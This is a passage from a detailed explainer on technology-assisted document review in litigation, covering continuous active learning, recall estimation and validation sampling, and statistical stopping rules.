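The experiment is imperfect evidence about real reviews. It counted a responsive document as found once it reached the reviewer, even if the reviewer then rejected it, so the recall figures overstate recall for the whole review. The simulated reviewer also never changed its answers from day to day, as a real one might. On the Enron tasks, it accepted only documents that Cormack's own team had submitted in 2009 after using a similar method, which may have favoured CAL. None of the collections had richness above 4%, and Cormack and Grossman expected CAL's advantage over random training to shrink in richer ones.

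Even so, the methods worked with labels from ordinary, fallible reviewers. The experiment gives little support to some lawyers' argument that a senior partner should label the training documents.

*Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) calls CAL the state of the art in legal discovery because it had outperformed other methods in every controlled study until then. But *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) suggests that active learning may work better at the start of a review than throughout. The 2014 results are partly compatible with that. On seven of the eight tasks, stopping uncertainty sampling at 8,000 training documents required reviewing only 1,000 to 6,000 more documents than CAL, but on the eighth, Matter D, it required reviewing 35,000 more.

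### Judgments needed for a million documents

A collection of a million documents with 1% richness contains 10,000 responsive documents. The FAS 140 and football tasks are close to this, with 9,514 and 8,850. Scaling their results to 10,000 gives rough estimates of how many human judgments each method needs to reach 75% recall. The two-stage estimates assume 8,000 training documents and a control set of 10,000. None of the estimates includes a validation sample.

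| Method | Control set | Training and review | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-stage, random training, filtered | 10,000 | 27,000–41,000 | 37,000–51,000 |
| Two-stage, uncertainty sampling, filtered | 10,000 | about 15,000 | about 25,000 |
| Two-stage, uncertainty sampling, unfiltered | 10,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| CAL, filtered | none | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |
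| S-CAL, unfiltered | none | about 2,700 | about 2,700 |

The S-CAL figure applies when the starting sample is the whole collection and a reviewer labels at most 30 documents from each batch. If each batch is 10% larger than the last, about 100 batches cover a million documents.

Filtered review can't require far fewer judgments than CAL, because a person must confirm 7,500 responsive documents to reach 75% recall, however good the software is. If reviewers also confirmed everything S-CAL selected, its total would rise to around 10,000 or more. Going far below CAL's total therefore requires skipping that confirmation. The gap between CAL and S-CAL grows with the size of the collection. For ten million documents at the same richness, CAL would need about 120,000 judgments, while S-CAL could still work from a sample of a million and need about 2,700.

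In this example the CAL review is filtered, but it still leaves 988,000 documents that nobody has read, about 2,500 of which are responsive.

Lawyers can also spend less time on each judgment. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Cormack and colleagues, 2018) simulates a version of CAL in which the reviewer sees a single sentence instead of the full document. Accuracy was comparable, and the method was more efficient, assuming a sentence takes less time to judge.

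### The Total Recall tracks

The Total Recall tracks at TREC in 2015 and 2016 let other teams test their methods against CAL on shared collections. Each team's system submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately reported whether each was relevant. The aim was to find nearly all the relevant documents with as few submissions as possible. In part of the test, teams handed over self-contained software, which ran without human help on collections the teams couldn't see.

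The organisers also gave every team a fully automatic CAL program as a baseline. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, report that no entry in either year consistently achieved higher recall with less effort than this baseline. Mihai Lupu entered modified versions of it in 2015. In his abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), he calls the baseline "extremely strong" and reports that none of his versions consistently beat it.

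The main collection in 2016 was 290,099 emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, with 34 topics. By the time the baseline had submitted twice as many documents as there were relevant ones, its average recall was 86%. Two commercial teams that combined software with human searching had recall of 72% and 79% at the same point. A San Francisco State University team modified the baseline and did slightly better than it on these emails, but not on the other two collections. The modified program took more than ten times as long to run.

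The track also tested whether a review with high recall could still miss the most important documents. Assessors marked some relevant documents as "important", and the baseline found 97% of those by the time it would have stopped, compared with 95% of all relevant documents. Keeling and colleagues later warned that lawyers who looked only at the highest-scoring documents would miss important ones. The track results suggest this risk is smaller when the software keeps retraining and reviewers continue far down the ranking.

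These results depend on the official labels, which the server used both to train the systems and to score them. Grossman and colleagues had three other assessors judge a sample of 50 documents for each topic. The baseline's recall at its stopping point was only 70% to 73% when scored against any one of these assessors, and 88% when scored against their majority vote. The software had learned the official assessor's view of relevance very well, but the other assessors only partly shared that view.

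The track's measure of effort also missed some differences in human work, because it counted documents submitted, not documents read. The baseline needed a judgment on every document it submitted, but one of the commercial teams, the e-Discovery Team, reported in NIST's *Proceedings* (2016) that its searchers had found 34,723 relevant documents while reading only 6,957, in about 234 hours. The team claimed average recall of 88%, measured against labels it had corrected itself. Against the official labels, its recall when it chose to stop was 74%.

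### Commercial interests

The track gave outside teams a fair chance to beat CAL, but its organisers had a stake in the result. A competitor, the e-Discovery Team (2017), pointed out that Cormack and Grossman helped to coordinate the track, built the baseline and entered their own systems. They and their colleagues had also used machine learning to choose which documents the assessors judged, which could have favoured similar methods. However, the results were similar on three collections that other people had labelled independently.

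Cormack and Grossman also have a commercial stake in the methods. They have registered "Continuous Active Learning" and "CAL" as trademarks, which they disclose in their 2020 chapter. Their patent on S-CAL, *Systems and Methods for a Scalable Continuous Active Learning Approach*, dates from June 2020 and refers to their earlier active learning patent, filed in 2013. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) compares their own CAL tool with a leading provider's in an Irish lawsuit.

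Cormack and Grossman's rivals have commercial interests too. The e-Discovery Team used software from the vendor Kroll Ontrack and said it had entered the 2016 track mainly to test the method it used commercially. Cormack and Grossman published their 2014 evaluation toolkit and the Total Recall baseline, so other researchers can check the methods, but the products lawyers buy are harder to assess. In 2020, Grossman and Cormack wrote that nobody had independently evaluated the commercial tools whose vendors claimed to use methods similar to CAL.

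## Estimating what the review missed

A CAL review of a million documents may leave 988,000 of them unread. Lawyers can't count the responsive documents among those, so they estimate the number by having a person judge a random validation sample. The estimate can be badly wrong if the sample contains too few responsive documents or if the person judging it has a reason to find few.

### Sampling the whole collection

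The most direct method is to sample the whole collection, including both the documents the review selected and the ones it set aside. An expert judges every document in the sample. If *r* of them are responsive, and the review had found *f* of those, then

recall ≈ *f* / *r*

Suppose the expert reads 2,400 documents from a collection with richness of 1%. About 24 will be responsive. If the review found 19 of them, estimated recall is 79%. Each of the other 2,376 documents costs just as much to read but doesn't affect the recall estimate.

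Another sample of 2,400 would probably give a different answer. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For recall, which we can call *R*, the interval is approximately

*R* ± 1.96 × √(*R*(1 − *R*) / *r*)

With 19 of 24 found, the interval runs from 63% to 95%, so the review may have missed as few as 5% of the responsive documents or as many as 37%.

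The same formula gives the number of responsive documents the sample must contain for a chosen margin *m*:

*r* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *m*²

To estimate recall of 80% to within five percentage points, the expert needs about 246 responsive documents. Richness determines how many documents the expert has to read to find them.

| Richness | Documents to sample for 246 responsive ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,460 |
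| 1% | 24,600 |
| 0.25% | 98,400 |

If 1% of a million documents are relevant, a CAL review needs about 12,000 judgments to reach 75% recall. Measuring that recall to within five percentage points would take about twice as many judgments as the review itself. If the parties accept a margin of ten points, the sample shrinks to about 6,200 documents, which is still about half the number judged in the review.

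Lawyers often read about 2,400 documents and describe the sample as having a margin of error of 2%. Grossman and Cormack call this a fallacy in their 2020 chapter. A sample of that size can estimate any share of the whole collection to within two percentage points, but two percent of a million documents is 20,000, twice the number of responsive documents in the collection at 1% richness. The margin is smaller when responsive documents are rare, but lawyers can calculate it only after somebody has read the sample. The margin for recall is also far wider than this margin for richness.

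Some lawyers use a cheaper method, in which they estimate the total number of responsive documents from a random sample before the review starts, then stop when reviewers have accepted 70% of that number. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a 2024 paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues about an Irish lawsuit, describes this as one of two typical methods. If 24 of 2,400 sampled documents are responsive, the best estimate for a collection of a million is 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 6,400 to 14,900. When reviewers have accepted 7,000 documents, recall might therefore be only 47%, if the true total is at the upper end of the interval. The lower end is less than the number they have already accepted.

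### Sampling only the null set

The other typical method is an elusion test, in which somebody reads a random sample of the null set. If *y* of the *n* sampled documents are responsive, elusion is *y* / *n*. Multiplying elusion by the size of the null set gives the number of documents the review missed, and then

recall ≈ found / (found + missed)

Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are responsive. The software selects 50,000 documents, so the null set holds the other 950,000. If elusion is 0.3%, the software has missed 2,850 responsive documents and found 7,150, so its recall is 71.5%. A lawyer who reports only that 99.7% of the discarded documents were irrelevant is telling the truth, but leaves out that the software missed more than a quarter of the responsive documents.

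The missed documents are hard to count because they are rare. A sample of 2,400 from this null set would contain about seven responsive documents, which gives a 95% interval of about 1,100 to 5,700 for the number missed. The corresponding range for recall is 56% to 87%, even if the lawyers know exactly how many responsive documents they found.

A sample with no responsive documents is reassuring, but the review may still have missed many. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if 1,600 sampled documents contain none, the true elusion could still be as high as 0.23% at 95% confidence. In a null set of 950,000, that is nearly 2,200 documents. Recall could then be as low as 77% for a review that had found 7,150 responsive documents, and as low as 31% for one that had found only 1,000.

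### Recall for the whole review

The 71.5% in this example is the recall of the software alone. In filtered review, people then read the 50,000 documents the software selected. Suppose they accept 8,000, of which 6,000 are responsive by the expert's standard, and reject 42,000, of which 1,150 are responsive. The reviewers' own recall is 6,000 out of 7,150, or 84%. Recall for the whole review, which Grossman and Cormack call end-to-end recall, is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.

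End-to-end recall is the product of the recall at each stage, here 71.5% × 84%. The product is exact if each stage's recall is measured only on the documents that reached that stage. If lawyers measure each stage on the whole collection, the product can exaggerate the loss, because the keywords and the classifier may both miss the same oddly worded document, which the review loses only once.

Grossman and Cormack calculate that if search terms, software and reviewers each have recall of 85%, removing the search terms raises recall for the whole review from 61% to 72%. They therefore advise against keyword culling before TAR and, where it is unavoidable, recommend very broad keywords. They also criticise a 2013 ruling in litigation over Biomet's hip implants, in which the court concluded that the TAR process had missed a "comparatively modest number of documents". The search terms used before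 TAR had recall of only about 60%, so recall for the whole review must have been substantially lower.

An elusion test can hide the reviewers' mistakes as well. It normally assumes that every document the reviewers accepted is responsive, and it looks for missed documents only among those nobody read. In the example above, that gives an estimate of 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,850), or 74%, although the true figure is 60%. If the person reading the elusion sample is also strict and recognises only half of the responsive documents in it, the estimate rises to 85%.

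### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A stratified sample avoids this problem. Lawyers divide the collection into strata according to what happened to each document, and draw a separate random sample from each stratum. The best-known example is the order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), in which a federal magistrate judge in Illinois set out a validation protocol for all parties, whether they used TAR or had people read every document. Maura Grossman, the special master appointed to help manage the case, also signed the order.

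For a TAR review, the protocol has three strata:

- **Documents the review identified as responsive.** The expert reads 500 of these to see how many really are. Privileged documents count, since the review did find them. An attachment that merely travels with a responsive email doesn't count unless it is responsive itself.
- **Documents a human reviewer rejected.** Another 500 show how often reviewers threw out responsive documents that had reached them.
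- **Documents that TAR excluded from human review.** The expert reads 2,000 of these, because responsive documents should be rarest here and a small sample might contain none.

If a party used only manual review, the last stratum doesn't exist, and the expert reads 2,500 of the rejected documents instead of 500. The test therefore covers 3,000 documents for either kind of review.

The protocol estimates the number of responsive documents in each stratum by multiplying the stratum's size by the share of its sample that is responsive. The table applies this to the example of a million documents, using plausible sample results.

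| Stratum | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 8,000 | 500 | 375 | 6,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 42,000 | 500 | 14 | 1,176 |
| Excluded by TAR | 950,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 2,850 |

Estimated recall is the first total divided by the sum of all three, 6,000 / 10,026, or 60%.

The order doesn't require a confidence interval, but one can be calculated. Let *p* be the responsive share of a stratum's sample. The variance of that stratum's total, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is roughly size² × *p*(1 − *p*) / sample size. If *A* is the estimated number found, with variance *V*(*A*), and *B* is the estimated number missed, with variance *V*(*B*), then

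margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*B*² *V*(*A*) + *A*² *V*(*B*)) / (*A* + *B*)²

Here *B* is the sum of the last two strata, and *V*(*B*) is the sum of their variances. The margin is about 14 points, so recall is probably between 46% and 74%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the six responsive documents in the last sample. Each represents 475 documents in the stratum, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate by almost three points.

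Stratifying improves precision modestly. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents from the same collection would contain about 30 responsive ones and have a margin of error of about 18 points. More usefully, the separate totals show where the review failed. In this example the software missed more than twice as many responsive documents as the reviewers, so retraining the software would probably help more than retraining the reviewers.

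Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review when an expert has judged the sample under the protocol. But a review can be adequate with somewhat lower recall, or inadequate with recall in this range or above it. The parties must therefore also consider whether the responsive documents the sample shows the review missed are new and important or marginal and repetitive. If the unproduced strata still hold a substantial number of documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the parties may have to repeat the validation. The producing party gives the requesting party its results and the missed documents that aren't privileged, an arrangement that other litigants have fought over.

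The protocol has one large gap, which is that it doesn't count responsive documents lost before the review. It defines the collection as the documents left after keywords and other culling, and assumes that the parties have already established that this collection is complete. If keywords had removed 30% of the responsive documents in the example, recall for the whole process would be about 42%, but recall measured under the protocol would still be 60%. The order did let requesting parties propose a limited number of people whose email the other side would not cull with keywords before using TAR.

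Grossman and Cormack's 2020 model protocol closes the gap by adding a fourth stratum for documents that keywords excluded. It samples 400 documents from each of the first two strata and 1,600 from each of the other two. Grossman and Cormack chose 400 because a sample of that size estimates a share to within five percentage points, and 1,600 because finding no responsive documents in a sample that large rules out elusion above 0.23%. Halving the five-point margin takes four times as many documents, while halving the 0.23% limit takes twice as many.

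### Why the expert judges blind

Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, the producing party shuffles all 3,000 documents together before the expert sees them. The expert must be an attorney who knows the case and may have worked on the original review. The expert can't know which stratum a document came from or how anyone judged it before. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 version also hides the software's score and puts the documents in random order. They cite several experiments on how the order and selection of documents affect relevance judgments, and argue that knowing a document's origin would influence any reviewer, whatever their motives.

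The Irish lawsuit shows what can happen without this precaution. The claim, worth about $1 billion, concerned the audits of a collapsed insurance company. To persuade the court that Grossman and Cormack's CAL tool was at least as good as a leading commercial one, the company's side had ten experienced barristers review 169,000 documents with both tools. The barristers worked at commercial rates and knew that their decisions would be used in the case.

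After each review with the commercial tool, the barristers who had done it read an elusion sample, as the tool's manufacturer recommended. Other barristers then read the same sample. For six of the ten categories of documents, an independent reviewer also judged a stratified sample blind. Harbison and colleagues and *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) both report the results. The table gives both papers' figures for the blind samples where they differ.

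| Category | Recall from elusion test: original reviewers | Recall from elusion test: other reviewers | Recall from blind stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% or 73% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% or 88% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% or 25% |
| Dealings with a separate entity | 67% | 93% | 42% or 43% |
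| Loans and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% or 59% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall than the blind samples in five of the six categories. For claims handling, though, the difference is either 20 points or one, depending on which paper is right. Harbison and colleagues attribute the higher recall to the reviewers' incentives. People who read an elusion sample know that it isn't supposed to contain responsive documents and that finding few will make recall look high. Consciously or not, they apply a stricter standard than they did during the review.

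A vague request makes it easier for reviewers to reject the documents in an elusion sample, which raises the recall estimate. In a seventh category, about the insurance market and the company's business model, the two elusion tests gave recall estimates of 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues say the category was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting practically everything in the sample.

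Bringing in new reviewers didn't solve the problem. Across the six categories in the table, the other barristers' elusion tests gave an average recall of 69%, compared with 70% for the original reviewers' tests. The two groups could also disagree widely about the same documents. For documents about how administrators had managed the company after its collapse, recall was 89% by the original reviewers' test and 15% by the other barristers' test.

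The first of those figures is almost certainly wrong. The barristers found about 8,100 relevant documents in this category with the commercial tool and about 23,500 with the CAL tool, after reading about the same number of documents with each. If those decisions were right, the commercial tool's recall was at most about 34%. Harbison and colleagues noticed that the CAL tool's steady supply of relevant documents seemed to make reviewers more willing to accept borderline ones. That would make 34% too low as an upper limit, but the barristers would have had to be wrong about most of the 23,500 for recall to reach 89%.

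There are two reasons for some caution about the blind figures. First, two of the researchers had developed the CAL tool, so a poor score for the commercial product's own validation method suits them. Second, the recall formula printed in both papers adds up responsive documents "in the sample" and doesn't mention scaling each stratum up to its full size. O'Halloran and colleagues say they followed the Broiler Chicken method, which includes that scaling, but if they left it out, the percentages could be substantially wrong. Two groups of barristers also disagreed widely when reading the same elusion sample, which is better evidence against the elusion test because it doesn't depend on the blind samples.

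### Whether recall can show that a review was adequate

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry. In 2013, Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks discussed how a party could use recall and other validation statistics to satisfy this rule. Grossman and Cormack replied in 2014 and questioned whether recall was a useful measure of success in discovery. Ahmadia and colleagues, who describe both articles, take a position similar to the reply's on one point. They advise lawyers not to define a complete review by a fixed recall target.

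The main argument for relying on recall is that lawyers are poor judges of their own searches. Even a rough estimate would have shown Blair and Maron's searchers that their recall was nearer 20% than 75%. If a random sample had contained 24 relevant documents, the searchers would have found about five of them, and the confidence interval for recall would have ended far below 75%. A requesting party also can't see the null set, so without a recall estimate it has little besides its opponent's assurances to judge the review by.

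Grossman and Cormack require recall estimates in their own protocols, but their 2020 chapter objects to treating 70% or 75% as a pass mark. They argue that a recall figure is meaningless unless one knows which stages of the review it covers and whose judgments it is measured against. As an extreme example, they take a set of expert judgments and change 30% of the responsive labels to non-responsive. The altered set has 70% recall against the original judgments, which might look adequate, but at most 49% against those of an independent expert, who would agree with only about 70% of the original labels.

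A fixed target can also be unfair to the producing party. If two competent reviewers agree on only about 70% of responsive documents, a party that had a single lawyer read everything carefully could still miss a 75% target. A target that doesn't account for how the reference standard was set may also reward a party for having the same lawyer do the review and the validation.

Recall also gives important and trivial documents equal weight. Grossman and Cormack think that 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical review may resemble one another and matter little, while a small number of unusual documents matter a great deal. A review could report 70% recall after finding all of the similar documents and none of the unusual ones. Random sampling is a poor way to detect this, because a sample with only a handful of missed documents will probably include few unusual ones. Grossman and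 Cormack recommend using keywords to search the null set for the kinds of evidence it might contain, much as an auditor picks out suspicious transactions to examine.

High recall can make a production less useful. In litigation over airline fares, one defendant's production had 97% recall but only 17% precision. The requesting party received about 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive.

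These objections apply most strongly when a recall figure is used to prove that a review was good enough, and much less when it is used as a warning that the review was inadequate. If an expert reviewing blind finds recall of 30%, the producing party has a lot to explain, whatever the exact margin of error. The figure is harder to interpret in the middle of the range, where most competent reviews fall and an affordable sample can't distinguish 65% from 80%.

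One solution is to compare TAR's recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything, instead of with a fixed target. In 2020 Grossman and Cormack proposed giving the validation sample to two equally qualified teams, with one team's judgments serving as the standard and the other's as a control. If the actual review scored at least as well as the control team, it would be as good as manual review. They said nobody had yet used this method.

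Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) develop the idea further in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*. They argue that a recall estimate is valid only if it rests on independent judgments, and useful only for comparing one method with another. Lawyers, they say, seldom meet either condition. In many lawsuits, the same reviewers' decisions train the software, determine when the review ends and validate the result. The paper presents two strategies that build blind judgments into the TAR process, so that lawyers can compare its recall with that of an exhaustive manual review without carrying one out. It illustrates both strategies with the Irish insurance lawsuit.

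Comparing TAR with a second competent lawyer changes what a recall figure means. Suppose TAR has recall of 68% by the expert's standard. The requesting party has lost nothing through the use of software if the lawyer would have reached 65% on the same documents, but it has lost a good deal if the lawyer would have reached 85%. A fixed target of 70% would reject the review in both cases. Like an ordinary recall estimate, the comparison needs a sample with enough responsive documents. If 1% of the collection is responsive, a random sample of 2,400 documents would contain only about 24 responsive ones, too few to distinguish reliably between a lawyer who finds 65% and one who finds 85%.

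## Deciding when to stop reviewing

After a CAL review ends, a validation sample can show how much the review missed, but lawyers have to decide when to stop while reviewers are still reading. A stopping rule is a fixed procedure for making that decision. It can fail by ending the review before it reaches the intended recall, or by letting the review continue at great expense after that point.

### Three kinds of stopping rule

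*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) sorts stopping rules by the information they use. Some rules rely on a random sample, some change how the review selects documents, and heuristic rules use only the decisions reviewers make anyway.

Under Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, a person starts by reading random documents until they have found ten responsive ones, but does not give the software those labels. The review then runs as usual and ends when reviewers have found all ten. The chance that all ten are among the first 70% of responsive documents the review finds is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a review that follows the rule will very probably have recall of at least 70%. But if even one of the ten was mislabelled and isn't responsive, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the review may continue almost to the end of the collection.

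In S-CAL, reviewers label only a random part of each large batch. The method estimates the number of relevant documents in each batch and adds these estimates to get a total for the collection. If the total is 10,000 and the target is 70%, the cutoff is the score above which there are an estimated 7,000 relevant documents. Stopping rules of this kind need no separate sample, but they work only with their own method of selecting documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder point out in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) that most lawyers use commercial software whose selection method they can't change, and that they often want to add documents from keyword searches.

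The knee method is a heuristic with no statistical guarantee. Responsive documents come quickly at the start of a CAL review and slowly at the end, so a graph of the number found against the number read bends like a knee. The method locates the bend and compares the rate at which reviewers found responsive documents before and after it. Once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 responsive ones, they stop when the earlier rate is at least six times the later one. Suppose the first 10,000 documents included 7,000 responsive ones and the next 5,000 included 300. The rate has fallen from 70% to 6%, nearly twelvefold, so the review ends. The method adds nothing to the cost of the review, but Cormack and Grossman designed it for 70% recall and didn't explain how to adapt it to another target.

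Other heuristics are cruder. One ends the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each responsive document found. The number 2,399 is lawyers' usual sample size for a 2% margin of error and has no particular connection with when a review should end.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Many practitioners label a random sample in advance, check after every batch what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has found, and stop as soon as that share reaches the target. On average, this ends the review too early.

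Suppose the target recall is 50% and the sample contains ten responsive documents. The review ends when reviewers reach the fifth, because estimated recall is then 50%. If all the responsive documents are lined up in the order the review finds them, the ten in the sample divide the line into eleven gaps that are equal on average. The fifth is therefore 5/11 of the way along on average, which makes average true recall about 45%. Lewis and colleagues derive this result formally. With 100 responsive documents in the sample, the average is 49.5%, so a large sample nearly removes the bias, but about half of reviews still fall short of the target.

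Drawing a new sample for each check makes the problem worse. In one common procedure, lawyers review until responsive documents become rare, sample the null set, and stop if the sample contains no responsive documents. Otherwise they add the sample to the training set and continue reviewing. If elusion is 0.3%, a sample of 500 contains no responsive documents 22% of the time. If elusion stays near 0.3% over five rounds, the chance of passing at least once is 72%.

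An estimate of a review's effectiveness fluctuates above and below the true value, so someone who stops at the first good result is more likely to stop on an overestimate. *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) reports this bias, and *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (2013), by the same researchers, explains it.

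Their remedy is to finish training first, by any method, and then test the final classifier once on a fresh sample. The lawyers can choose the size of that sample just before the test. If the classifier seems to be far above the target, a small sample will probably confirm it, but a classifier barely above the target needs a large one. Some extra training can therefore reduce the total amount of review by allowing a smaller test sample. However, the classifier may fail the test, and the lawyers can't simply keep testing until it passes.

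### A valid rule for a one-phase review

A single final test suits a two-phase review, which has a finished classifier to test. In a one-phase review such as continuous active learning (CAL), reviewing documents also trains the classifier, and lawyers want to know during the review whether they can stop. Lewis and colleagues solved this problem by treating the stopping point as the unknown quantity instead of recall.

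Imagine that the review continued to the last document. Every responsive document would then have a position in the reading order, and recall would reach 80% at the position by which reviewers had found 80% of them. Statisticians call this position the 0.8 quantile. Estimating a quantile from a random sample is a standard problem. The lawyers draw a sample with *r* responsive documents and decide in advance to stop at the *j*th one the review finds. For a recall target *t* and 95% confidence, *j* is the smallest number for which

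Σ (from *k* = 0 to *j* − 1) C(*r*, *k*) *t*^*k* (1 − *t*)^(*r* − *k*) ≥ 0.95

Here C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *r*. The sum is the probability that fewer than *j* of the sample documents come before the 80% point. When that probability is at least 95%, a review that waits for the *j*th document reaches the target at least 95% of the time. Because the lawyers fix *j* before the review, they can check progress as often as they like without introducing bias.

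For a target of 80%, the rule gives these stopping points:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 63 | 56 | 89% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The sample must contain at least 14 documents, because 0.8¹³ is slightly more than 5% and 0.8¹⁴ is slightly less. The Target rule is a special case in which the review must find every document in the sample. Lewis and colleagues consider it the only earlier rule for one-phase reviews that has a valid statistical guarantee.

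### The cost of overshooting

All the samples in the table give the same assurance that recall will reach 80%, but they differ in how far recall is likely to exceed it. With a sample of 14 documents, reviewers can't stop until they have found all 14, including the most obscure, whereas with a sample of 158 they can stop with 23 still unfound.

Lewis and colleagues argue that extra recall, which researchers had often treated as a bonus, is a major expense. Responsive documents become scarcer as the review goes on, so each additional percentage point takes more reading. A producing party also doesn't want to give its opponent 90% of the responsive documents if its obligation is 80%, although the requesting party would see this differently.

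The total cost of a review can be written as

cost = *vS* + [*a*₁*Q* + *a*₀(*n* − *Q*)] + [*b*₁(*T* − *Q*) + *b*₀(*m* − *T* + *Q*)]

The term *vS* is the cost of the validation sample, which has *S* documents at *v* each. The first bracket is the cost of training and review. Reviewers have read *n* documents when they stop, at a cost of *a*₁ for each of the *Q* responsive ones and *a*₀ for each of the others. The second bracket is the penalty for finding fewer than the *T* responsive documents the target requires. Someone must then read *m* more documents to find the rest, at a cost of *b*₁ for each responsive one and *b*₀ for each of the others. If the review has reached the target, the penalty is zero. Both brackets come from *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), and the certification study adds the cost of the sample.

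Consider again a million documents with 10,000 responsive ones, and let every judgment cost one unit. Suppose that at recall *R*, reviewers must read 1/(1 − *R*) documents to find the next responsive one, which means five at 80% recall, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Reaching 75% recall then takes about 13,900 documents, close to the earlier estimate of 12,000 for CAL, and reaching 80% takes about 16,100. On this assumption, reviewers who wait for the *j*th of *r* sample documents read an average of

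10,000 × (1/*r* + 1/(*r* − 1) + … + 1/(*r* − *j* + 1))

documents. The table compares two sample sizes, with rounded figures.

| | 14 responsive documents in the sample | 30 responsive documents in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall when the review ends | 93% | 90% |
| Validation sample | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Training and review, on average | 32,500 | 24,900 |
| Penalty for falling short, on average | 100 | 70 |
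| **Total, on average** | **34,000** | **28,000** |
| Total exceeded in 5% of reviews | 57,500 | 38,800 |

Reading 1,600 more documents for the sample saves reading about 7,600 in the review. The penalty is small because either review falls short only about 4% of the time, and usually not by much. But a larger sample doesn't always reduce the total. A sample with 158 responsive documents would require reading 15,800 documents, and the review would require about 19,100 more, for a total of 34,900.

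Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 160,882 news articles and nine topics, drawing 100 random samples of each size. On a topic of medium richness and difficulty, the longest review using a sample with 14 responsive documents took 14 times as many judgments as the longest using a sample with 30. On a difficult topic with 3% richness, one review using a sample with 14 responsive documents took about 152,000 judgments, nearly as many as reading every article. Algeria, a rare but easy topic, was the exception. Finding each responsive document for the sample took about 410 random documents, while the review itself found all the responsive documents within 6,400, so the smallest sample required the fewest judgments overall.

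The cost equation also shows that CAL can be the wrong method when training judgments cost much more than later ones. Senior lawyers may bill up to $1,000 an hour and contract lawyers about $40, so a firm that wants senior lawyers to train the software should keep training short. Yang and colleagues compared CAL with a two-stage review that used uncertainty sampling, assuming that each stopped at the best possible moment. The two-stage review cost 10% to 21% more than CAL when every judgment cost the same, but 22% to 40% less when a training judgment cost ten times as much as a later one. Cormack and Grossman had counted every judgment equally in their 2014 experiment, which favoured CAL.

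### Recent stopping rules

Random samples are expensive, so much recent research tries to predict the stopping point from the review itself. *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) builds on a method that fits a curve to the rate at which reviewers find responsive documents and extends it to the unread ones. The paper adds a classifier's predictions about those unread documents. On the Enron emails, with a recall target of 90%, this reduced the share of documents reviewers had to read from 43% to 9%, and recall was still above the target, at 97%.

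*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) presents GRLStop, which learns when to stop by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. GRLStop divides the ranked documents into 100 batches. After each batch, it stops or continues based on the recall target, the share of responsive documents in the batches already read, and a classifier's predictions for the rest. In training, its total reward is highest when it stops exactly at the target.

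The table compares the two methods at a target of 80%. Both studies ranked the documents with Cormack and Grossman's CAL software.

| Collection | 2023 method: share read | 2023 method: topics that reached 80% | GRLStop: share read | GRLStop: topics that reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (2 topics) | 8.8% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Jeb Bush emails (34 topics) | 2.7% | 100% | 1.0% | 94% |
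| News articles (45 topics) | 3.6% | 100% | 1.5% | 78% |
| Medical literature (three datasets) | 14–21% | 100% | about 5% | 63–70% |

GRLStop overshoots much less, but on the medical literature it missed the target for about a third of the topics. That may be acceptable if the aim is to come close on average, but not if a party has promised its opponent 80% recall. The evidence for lawsuits is limited to two Enron topics. When Bin-Hezam and Stevenson removed the classifier's predictions, the standard version stopped after 1% of the Enron emails, with average recall of only 50%, whatever the target. GRLStop was also trained on other topics from the same email collections, and lawyers starting a new case seldom have earlier reviews of the same documents to train it on.

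### Stopping when the next document isn't worth its cost

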